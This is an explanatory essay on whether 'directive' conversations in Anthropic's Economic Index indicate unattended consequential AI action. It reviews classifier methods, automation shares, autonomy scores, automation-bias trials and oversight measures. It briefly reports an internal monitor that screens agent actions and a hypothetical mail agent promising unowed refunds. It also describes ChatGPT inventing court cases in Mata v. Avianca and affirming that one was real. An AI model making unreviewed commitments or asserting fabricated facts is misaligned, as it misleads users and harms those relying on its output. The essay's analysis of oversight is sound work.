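# Does a directive conversation count as unattended consequential action by an AI system?

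## The question and the terms it needs

A directive conversation is one in which a user delegates a complete task to an AI system with minimal interaction. The category comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic sorts samples of its users' conversations by how user and model share the work, and since February 2025 it has published the results in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. Several steps separate a request from its effect, but some readers skip them when the directive share rises and conclude that AI systems are acting on their own more often and that the risks of unsupervised action are growing.

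Suppose a technical writer gives Claude a page of software documentation and asks for it in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and links. Claude returns the formatted page. The writer reads it, perhaps fixes a heading, and publishes it or throws it away. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly this request to illustrate the directive category in the first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* The writer hands over the whole task, but the model only returns text to the person who asked for it.

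Suppose a company gives an AI system access to its mailbox and order records and lets it answer customers overnight. The system reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply and sends it. If it promises a refund the company does not owe, the customer has the promise by morning. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning about this kind of hazard from Salesforce, a large seller of customer-management software, that an AI system could send emails no sales manager has reviewed.

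In both cases someone hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth, but only the overnight system affects the world without a person in between. Handa and colleagues also found requests to draft business email among the directive conversations in their sample, so the subject matter does not explain the difference. Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, returned only text at the time, so those users got a draft that went out only if they sent it themselves.

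### Conversations, turns, tool calls and agents

In the early Economic Index figures, a conversation is a single chat, consisting of a message, a reply and whatever follows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic conceded in the study that the field has no agreed definition. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post of April 2026, emphasizes self-direction. In that post, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person's input.

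In the post's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and amount, assigns a category and enters the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might stop to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and continue once the user agrees. Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but not file them.

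The same errand illustrates the units that usage studies count. Each use of a tool, such as one entry in the expense system, is a tool call. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, so the question about the expense policy ends one turn and the user's answer starts another. A session is a connected series of turns. Processing a stack of receipts could therefore take one session, two turns and several dozen tool calls, and a researcher who counted sessions would report far less activity than one who counted tool calls.

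The word "conversation" now covers more than it did. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that most use of Claude a year earlier had been chat, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long agentic tasks. The company attributed the change to Claude Code, its coding agent, and Cowork, an agent that manages files and works across several applications. The report's "Claude conversations" include both chat and Cowork. A directive conversation in the newer data may therefore be a session in which Claude operates other software, rather than a request for text as in the first figures.

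An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model without going through a chat window. The overnight mail system would probably reach Claude this way. Anthropic receives each request, but it acknowledged in the agent study that it has no reliable way to group a customer's separate requests into sessions. It also cannot see whether a person later checks the result.

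### A three-part test

An unattended consequential action meets three conditions:

1. The AI system itself produces the effect.
2. The effect matters and is hard to undo.
3. No person was in a position to stop it in time.

The Markdown request does not meet the first condition, because the writer decides whether to use the page. The mistaken refund promise meets all three. Each condition is a matter of degree, and this working definition is meant to distinguish several things that people tend to conflate under the word "autonomy".

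When an AI agent sends an email, it is clear enough who produced the effect. It is less clear when a programmer copies a script out of a chat and runs it without reading it. On this definition, the programmer produced the effect, because they took the last step and could have declined to. But they contributed almost no judgment, and the danger may be just as great.

An action's weight is also distinct from its reversibility. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, but many irreversible actions hardly matter. For the same study, Anthropic had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the group of actions that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Nobody can unsend a reminder, but few people would need to. Deleting a customer database matters a great deal, even when an engineer can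 restore it from a good backup. The refund promise lies somewhere between these cases, since a second email can withdraw the offer but the customer may already have read it.

For the human's role, the definition follows Anthropic's view that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving every action. Someone who watches an agent work and can interrupt it meets this standard, but someone who reads the log the next morning does not, at least for mail sent overnight. Some actions in a session can be attended while others are not. In Claude's settings, as Anthropic describes them, a user can let Claude read a calendar without asking each time and still require approval before it sends an invitation.

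*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It calls for human decisions at set points, with the amount of oversight depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The oversight can be approval beforehand, live monitoring or review in batches. Batch review may be enough for edits to a draft, but it comes too late for the overnight email.

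A person assigned to review an AI system's work may also review little of it in practice. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Anyone with that much to read will skim it or read only some of it.

Cases where software does what the definition requires of a person are harder to classify. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that an automated monitor checks every action of its internal research and engineering agents before the action runs. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. After the actions have run, a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of those cases reach a human. If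 no employee is following an agent, an action that clears the monitor is unattended under the third condition, even though it has been checked. It seems better to record the monitor as a separate safeguard than to stretch "person" to cover it.

### How directive use came to stand for autonomy

The question arises partly because there are so few other public figures on delegation to AI. When the first Economic Index appeared, Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. Anthropic's conversation labels are among the few such figures published repeatedly, and on its dashboard Anthropic describes automating and augmenting work as a preference for delegating to Claude or for collaborating with it. Other public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found in its *Frontier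 AI Trends Report* that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers, which are much closer to consequential action than reformatting a page.

Anthropic's own wording encouraged people to read directive conversations as unattended action. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) stated that "Users are entrusting Claude with more autonomy", and gave as evidence a rise in the directive share of Claude.ai conversations from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. It suggested that models may have become better at producing what users want on the first attempt, so that users need fewer follow-ups, that users may have grown more confident about handing over whole tasks, or that the mix of users may have changed. Any of these could raise the directive share without Claude taking more actions outside the chat window.

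Appel and colleagues drew consequences for the labour market from the rise. If better models simply widen the set of tasks that AI can do, the workers who perform those tasks face a greater risk of displacement. If users are learning to delegate, the people who adapt best may see higher demand and better pay. Semafor, in *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025), interpreted the report similarly but changed a figure about uses into one about companies. It wrote that three-quarters of companies working with Claude use it for full task delegation, whereas the report's figure was that 77% of business uses through the API show automation patterns.

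Other outlets shifted from describing work to describing oversight. Axios had already contrasted a "collaborator" with an "autonomous helper" in February 2025. PYMNTS, in *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, treated a November 2025 sample as a measure of how much people supervise. In that sample, 52% of conversations were in the augmentation group and 45% in the automation group, and PYMNTS described the automated requests as hands-off. The newsletter Break a Pencil inferred from the rise to 39% that users were abandoning collaboration entirely, while product teams kept building review workflows and approval steps. A 39% share is weak support for such a strong claim, and a user who skips the back-and-forth may still read the result carefully.

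The trade site PPC Land described something closer to consequential action in its coverage of Anthropic's API data from early 2026. It singled out automated trading and market operations as a category in which a human is largely absent from individual interactions. The tasks it listed were monitoring market positions, proposing investments and informing traders of market conditions. A person or another program still has to act on a proposal, and when the system informs a trader, there is a person between the system and any resulting action.

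FIR Risk, a small risk-intelligence firm, made the explicit security argument in *INTEL-15*, a note of April 2026. Citing both the rise to 39% and the 77% figure, the firm concluded that "The human is leaving the loop." It argued that people who collaborate with AI review outputs and catch errors, including security errors. An organisation that automates lets the agent choose software dependencies, handle authentication and decide which data to access, and those choices may reach live systems before anyone has looked at them. The firm recommended human checkpoints for deployment, access to credentials and changes to data pipelines, but not for formatting and documentation, which include the request Handa and colleagues used to illustrate directive use.

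The mechanism is plausible for coding agents with access to live systems, but the figures do not establish it. The 27% and 39% describe chats on Claude.ai. The 77% comes from API traffic and covers all automation, including exchanges in which feedback goes back to the model for another attempt, yet FIR Risk presented all of it as full delegation. The firm also wrote that automation had overtaken augmentation in enterprise settings, but Appel and colleagues had reported this change for Claude.ai. By the time the note appeared, Anthropic had reported that augmentation was back to just over half of conversations there. The note also cites research in which engineers could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are mostly out of the loop.

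Part of the confusion comes from the word "delegate". *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes delegation from usage. A worker delegates by deciding, before any use, to transfer the rights and responsibilities for a task and its outcome. By that standard, the technical writer delegated very little, because they used a tool and remained answerable for the page. The company with the overnight mail system handed over the decision about what to send.

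"Autonomy" is similarly ambiguous. Appel and colleagues used it for users who ask for a complete task in one go. In the agent study, Anthropic used it for how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. The company has since begun to measure autonomy separately from the directive label. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) listed the degree of autonomy that users give Claude as a separate measure, and by June it was scoring, from 1 to 5, how much decision-making a user leaves to the model. The June report's example of a directive request is "translate this document", and Anthropic found that translations are among the outputs that involve the least autonomy.

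## How a conversation gets the label "directive"

Whether a conversation is labeled directive depends on how the user hands over the work. Handa and colleagues published their procedure and the full prompt, so anyone can see which facts about a conversation affect the label.

### From a sample of chats to five patterns

The researchers sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from Free and Pro accounts between 16 and 23 December 2024. They excluded business customers, meaning Team and Enterprise accounts and all API traffic. They analyzed the sample with Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude answers set questions about each conversation and researchers work with the aggregated answers.

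One of these questions was about the occupational task in the conversation, such as correcting errors in software. Another was about what Handa and colleagues call the collaboration pattern, and "directive" is one of the possible answers. The researchers combined the answers to both questions to see which patterns people use for which tasks. Most directive conversations involved writing or generating other content, and the pattern was also common in schoolwork such as geometry problems.

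Claude receives the transcript and a short prompt. The prompt instructs it to identify "the primary collaboration pattern" and to focus on how the human structures requests and engages with the assistant. The prompt then lists five patterns, each with a one-line definition. Claude writes two or three sentences of reasoning that mention specific examples from the conversation, then names one pattern. It can answer "None" if it is unsure or has too little context.

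The table gives the definitions in slightly shortened form, with the examples that Handa and colleagues used to illustrate them.

| Pattern | Group | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user delegates a complete task with minimal interaction | Format technical documentation in Markdown |
| Feedback loop | Automation | User and AI go back and forth, and the user mainly passes on feedback from the environment | Fix an error in a Python script, then fix the different error that appears next |
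| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and AI go back and forth, and the user refines the AI's output | Draft a marketing strategy, then add concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants to understand something and is not mainly after a finished task | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user has the AI check the user's own work | Check the logic of a database query that looks for duplicate customers |

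The prompt contains the definitions but not the examples or the word "automation." The researchers themselves grouped directive and feedback-loop conversations as automation and the other three patterns as augmentation.

Each conversation gets one label, based on the pattern that appears most often in it. Suppose someone asks Claude five questions about a tax rule and then has it write a letter to the tax office. That conversation would probably be labeled "learning", although the letter is the part most likely to affect anyone.

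The prompt also includes an instruction to use "None" liberally, on the grounds that only some conversations will fit a pattern. Claude rarely does. Appel and colleagues reported in January 2026 that 3.9% of Claude.ai conversations fell outside both groups in August 2025, and 3.0% in November. So nearly every chat gets a label, presumably including many ambiguous ones. A typical example is a chat that stops after one reply, which looks like minimal interaction whether the user was happy with the reply, gave up on it, or went off to rewrite it in a word processor.

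Human raters checked 150 conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and judged that 90.7% had received the best of the five labels.

Anthropic can check some of its other classifiers against firmer evidence than human opinion. In a study of who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions, it compared the classifier's labels with telemetry, the usage data the product records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions the classifier marked as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the telemetry. Telemetry is less useful for checking the label "directive", which describes how a user asks for something and leaves no such trace in the files.

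The prompt does not cover which tools Claude had, whether anything changed outside the conversation, or whether a person checked the result. This omission mattered little in December 2024, when Claude.ai returned only text, but it matters more now that Anthropic applies the same patterns to agents. For a survey in its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, and calculated what share were directive or feedback loops. A request for a formatted page and a request that leads an agent to rewrite a company's payment software can both count as directive in such a sample.

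### A distinction from labour economics

Handa and colleagues took the distinction between automation and augmentation from labour economics, citing David Autor's 2015 article *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* Economists in this tradition break a job into tasks, such as debugging code or cutting hair, and study which of them a machine could perform. In automation, technology substitutes for human labour in a task, while in augmentation it complements the worker, which can raise the demand for labour.

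For this purpose it is reasonable to count the Markdown request as automation, because Claude saved someone the work of typing the headings and lists. If the technical writer then read the page carefully, that would reduce the labour saved only slightly, but the writer would have had a much better chance of catching a mistake. Handa and colleagues cautioned that the augmented share may be higher than they reported, since users might edit a response outside the chat window.

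The feedback loop is the clearest example of how poorly the economic category can measure supervision. In the paper's example, a programmer pastes in a script that gives an error, and Claude suggests a fix. The programmer runs the new version and reports a different error. Handa and colleagues found that in the vast majority of feedback-loop conversations, users relayed error messages like this while coding or debugging. In a chat without tools, the programmer is present at every step, runs every version of the script and can stop at any time. The conversation still counts as automation because the human contributes little beyond relaying messages between the computer and the model.

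A coding agent can run the script, read the error and try again by itself, so the programmer may need to type only the first request. The label would then probably change from feedback loop to directive. Both count as automation, so the automation share can stay flat while people stop running the code themselves, which is arguably the more important change for anyone worried about unattended action. The directive share would rise, but it also rises when people ask for more translations.

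The boundary between the feedback loop and task iteration has also become less clear. In the original prompt, users in a feedback loop mainly report what happened in the environment, while users who refine the output fall under task iteration. By September 2025, Appel and colleagues were describing feedback loops more loosely, as users automating tasks and giving Claude feedback as needed. In June 2026, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This closely resembles the earlier paper's example of task iteration, in which the user liked the draft strategy but wanted metrics added. The later wording may just be a loose summary of an unchanged prompt, but if the classifier has changed too, some conversations that once counted as augmentation now count as automation.

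Other economists do make review part of how they define automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can assign to people or to AI. A step is augmented if the AI performs it and a human verifies the output. It is automated if the AI completes it without direct human intervention and passes the result to the next AI step. In the paper's example, a data scientist has an AI fetch the data, build the analysis and draft a report, but checks only the report, so fetching and analysing are automated and drafting is augmented.

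In Demirer and colleagues' model, a human must always verify an AI step that stands alone, so the Markdown request would be augmentation in their sense and automation in Anthropic's. The two senses are easy to confuse because Demirer and colleagues use Anthropic's Economic Index as their evidence on which tasks AI carries out. Someone who learned the word "automation" from their model could easily read "43% automation" as meaning that nobody checked 43% of the output, which Anthropic's classifier cannot establish.

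### The shares from 2024 to 2026

Handa and colleagues originally reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues restated these figures as 41% and 56%. The restated figures leave 3% for conversations that fit none of the patterns, so the original percentages probably excluded those conversations. The table uses the restated figures, and all of the figures are for Claude.ai.

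| Sample | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

In August 2025, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time, by about two percentage points. The directive share had grown mainly as the shares of task iteration and learning fell. In the same data, Appel and colleagues found that tasks involving new code had risen from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging and error correction had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. This fits their suggestion that users needed fewer follow-ups because models had improved.

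Three months later the directive share had fallen by seven points. Appel and colleagues found that the shift back towards augmentation occurred across a broad range of occupations and came mostly from users who iterated on a task with Claude. They thought new features might have encouraged this, including file creation, memory that persists between chats, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. They still believed the underlying trend was towards automation and that the August figures overstated its speed. The automation share was four points higher than at the start, but each sample covers only about a week, and three weeks spread over eleven months are weak evidence of a trend.

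The classifier also changed. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data and Sonnet 4.5 for the November data, while the report before those had used Sonnet 3.7. They also ran the August conversations through Sonnet 3.7, which classified 45% as automation, compared with 49% under Sonnet 4. Directive use still rose significantly with the older model, so the increase up to August does not look like a product of the switch. The later fall in automation is harder to interpret, because it was four points, the same as the gap between those two classifiers, and it coincided with another change of classifier. Appel and colleagues described such effects as modest, which is fair for a rise from 27% to 39% but less reassuring for a change of four points.

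Anthropic reported in March 2026 that augmentation on Claude.ai had increased slightly in the next sample, from February, because of small gains in validation and learning. PPC Land gave the new figure as 53%.

Another finding in that report complicates the idea that people delegate more as they come to trust the system. According to PPC Land, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to use Claude in a directive way, and more likely to iterate on a task or use Claude for learning. Anthropic acknowledged that this went against its earlier hypothesis that experienced users would automate more. People may learn to collaborate, or the early adopters who stayed may always have been a different sort of user. Either way, an influx of newcomers could raise the directive share without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic found that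 newer users brought simpler requests, such as haikus and sports scores.

API traffic has a much higher directive share than Claude.ai, at 64% compared with 32% in November 2025. Part of the gap reflects real differences in use, since companies build software that sends Claude the same kind of request repeatedly. Part of it may come from how Anthropic divides the data. Anthropic cannot reliably group API requests into sessions, so each record that Appel and colleagues analysed consists of one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A conversation with ten exchanges may become ten separate records, which probably raises the directive share because refinement is hard to recognise from one exchange.

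Agents make the units even harder to interpret. By February 2026 Claude Code accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic, and Anthropic said that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which then get separate task labels. Over the same three months, the automation share of API traffic fell sharply, which PPC Land attributed to a change in how workflows are classified. Whatever the reason, the fall seems unlikely to mean that software was acting less on its own, since a coding agent was taking up more of the traffic.

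### How much Claude decides

The 1-to-5 score for how much a user leaves Claude to decide is closer to the everyday meaning of autonomy than the directive label is. Appel and colleagues introduced the score in January 2026, and in their data the two measures can diverge across whole products. API traffic was twice as directive as Claude.ai in November 2025, yet Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average. A program that sends Claude thousands of emails to sort into fixed categories is highly directive but leaves the model little to decide. Someone on Claude.ai who spends half an hour planning a business with the model may leave it a lot to decide while staying involved throughout. The measures also diverged over time. Between November and February, according to PPC Land, the average autonomy score on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 to 3.41 while augmentation also rose. The change is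 tiny, but someone who used automation as a proxy for autonomy would have expected the score to fall.

The score is approximate. Anthropic validated its new Claude.ai classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, mainly to check that they were directionally correct, and Appel and colleagues warned against treating any of them as exact. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two products is therefore better evidence of which product leaves more to Claude than of how much more.

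In June 2026 Anthropic used the score to compare its products. It acknowledged at the start of its report that "Chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". The average score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets, and Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output compared. About a third of the overall gap arose because people use Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest because they delegated more to it when they asked for the same kind of work.

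Blog posts are the clearest example. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session producing one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar in both settings.

Anthropic concluded that the product people use probably matters more than the model. Opus, its most capable model class at the time of the first comparisons by model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. That difference could have explained Claude Code's higher score, since people may trust better models with more. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This would make sense if people expect to hand over a job to a coding agent but expect to talk in a chat window.

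These figures are better evidence of delegation than the directive share, because they distinguish requests with one obvious answer from those that leave Claude many choices. They still do not show that Claude acted unwatched. Apps, games and presentations got some of the highest autonomy scores, since anyone making them has to choose among many possible designs. But a presentation Claude designed can sit in a folder until its owner opens it. The overnight mail system might get a low score for sending a standard refund message, because choosing between a few templates takes little judgment, even though the customer would have been promised a refund by morning.

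Two kinds of work can get the same score even when their possible consequences differ greatly. In the November 2025 data, software development and personal life management both averaged about 3.5. A bad software change can break a service that thousands of people rely on, whereas a bad packing list mostly inconveniences one traveller. Distinguishing such cases requires looking at what the system did, as Anthropic tried to do with its separate 1-to-10 scores for tool calls.

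The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone was watching. A programmer can give Claude Code a broad instruction and follow every step on the screen, ready to interrupt, or give the same instruction and go to bed. Claude makes the same decisions in both cases, so a classifier that rates how much the user delegated should rate them the same.

The same goes for the blog post that took a single prompt. The user may have had much less influence on the wording than someone who went through 13 rounds in a chat, but if they read the draft before publishing it, they had just as much control over whether it went out. If the prompt also told Claude to publish the post, and Claude had access to the website, the user gave up that control, though the session would still contain one human prompt.

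## What people do with the output afterwards

When Claude answers in a chat window without using tools, its last action is to put text on a screen. The user may then read it closely or skim it, correct it, check it against another source, paste it into an email or close the window. The transcript records none of this unless the user comes back and mentions it. In the first Economic Index paper, Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see whether users copied code into their own software, worked suggestions into documents, checked facts elsewhere or took only loose inspiration from a reply. They therefore made no definitive claim about how much of Claude's output ends up in anyone's work.

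The researchers suspected they had understated augmentation because they couldn't see users' later edits. But anyone who uses the label to judge supervision can also overestimate it. Someone can spend twenty minutes refining a report with Claude and then send the final version without rereading it, and the classifier would probably still label that conversation task iteration.

### What people take away from a conversation

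Anthropic's June 2026 report gives an idea of how much output has no effect until a person uses it. Anthropic defines an artifact as the main output of a conversation, whether in the chat window or in a separate document, and found one in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

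An explanation of a tax rule changes what the user believes, and nothing else happens until the user fills in a form. A report has no effect on anyone else until its owner shares it. Even a database query that would delete thousands of records is harmless in a chat window, because someone still has to run it.

Cowork complicates this, because a document it produces might end up in a shared folder without the user copying it there. The classifier also records only the main output, so a session that produced a report and also sent a message could count as a report.

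The purpose of a conversation gives some idea of who a mistake would harm. In work conversations, Anthropic found that documents and reports made up 20% of outputs and email drafts 7%. Other people will presumably read many of these, and the user is often the last person who can correct mistakes before they do. In personal conversations, explanations and recommendations together made up 47% of outputs. Mistakes there usually affect the user most, and the user may have asked because they did not know the answer.

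### How often people check

Most people say they check AI output at least some of the time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Only 13% said they always checked. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as search results.

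Some respondents said they checked when the topic was important, when the output was for work or when a mistake would embarrass them. Others didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment. Respondents also gave reasons for not checking that were unrelated to the stakes. Some trusted the tool, and some used it to save time and saw checking as an extra step. One checked at first but grew more trusting after long use. People may therefore leave output unchecked even when it matters.

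Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues pointed out that this fails when the user cannot spot any of the errors. An invented but plausible date, for example, would get past these users.

Other surveys suggest much less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted output without checking it. The surveys covered different populations and probably asked different questions, which may explain why these figures differ so much from the 75%. Someone who checks the numbers in a client report but not a recipe could truthfully answer either way. All of these figures also depend on people remembering and admitting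 what they do.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) instead uses what people did in the chat. The researchers used a classifier to look for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning, in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. They compared conversations that produced an artifact with those that did not. "Artifact" has a narrower meaning here than in the June report. It covers things like code, documents and interactive tools, and only 12.3% of the conversations contained one.

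Users getting such an output were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. They were also 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

Anthropic suggested that users may not question a polished output because it looks finished. It also said that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that users may check the output elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The differences are small enough that any of these explanations could account for them.

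The study also found that users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not. This gives some support to the view that people who collaborate with AI scrutinise it more. Part of the difference may arise because someone who sends ten messages has more chances to voice a doubt than someone who sends two. The data also would not show whether a user distrusted the first reply and looked up the answer elsewhere. The sample left out the typical directive request, which ends after one reply, because it contained only conversations with several exchanges.

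### Whether readers notice mistakes

Reading an output offers little protection if the reader tends to believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

The review highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

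Those suggestions were simple categories. A language model also gives reasons, which could help a reader spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

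Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. The averages appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three faulty ones was probably larger. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some in the second group may never have seen the errors.

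In the trial, training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect physicians from it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that they would have done better alone.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to improve physicians' judgment. All 72 participants could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The researchers derived the ratings from three other language models, so some of the protection came from software that flagged doubtful answers. People who paste text from a chat window usually get no such warning.

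Citations seem like a remedy because they give the reader something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering and shows its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the sources supported it and could revise their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

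In 48 cases, however, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so CORA's wrong answers in the second group may simply have been more plausible. Still, these physicians had assessed the sources, which many people don't do with a chatbot's answer.

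An explanation written by AI may also make errors harder to notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers were correct, using different kinds of supporting information. They were worse at detecting errors when the support was an explanation from a language model. Their trust in the AI that had written the answers also increased, although they did not report trusting the explanation more than the other kinds of support.

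People outside medicine can be even more credulous. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly varied whether it was right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

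Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reported that in one of these experiments, with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The stakes were low, and people might be more careful with a letter that has their name on it. Shaw and Nave tested something close to this in another experiment by offering half the participants 20 cents and immediate feedback. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted more than half of it.

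Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they count differently. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI model. Their accuracy got worse after they saw the model's prediction in 0.6% of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition, they did harm by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 observations. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so this happened in about one in ten of the cases where it could have.

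The same distinction applies to CORA. Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or about 3%, but they gave up their own right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, or about 35%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 also include assessments where the advice was right. The rate across all decisions matters most to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system. The rate among wrong outputs is the relevant measure of how much protection a reader gives, because even a careless reader can have a low overall rate if the model is rarely wrong.

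Results from ordinary clinical work are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of the chatbot PreA, in which researchers compared notes from physicians who had its help with notes from those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but weaker evidence about whether they would have noticed a planted error.

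The third condition of the test for unattended consequential action concerns whether someone is in a position to stop a mistake. All the readers in these experiments were, but many let the mistake through. An effect is attended when a reader comes between it and the system, but it may still be harmful.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers who file invented citations are the best-documented example of people who use AI output without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in a New York federal court over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented court decisions. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

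Two people handled ChatGPT's output before it reached the court, and looking up the cases in a legal database would have exposed the problem. Schwartz had doubts at one point, but he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. He had also made a series of requests, first for arguments, then for supporting cases, then for details of those cases. A classifier might well have labeled that conversation "learning" or "task iteration" rather than "directive", so the directive label would not have helped identify the risk.

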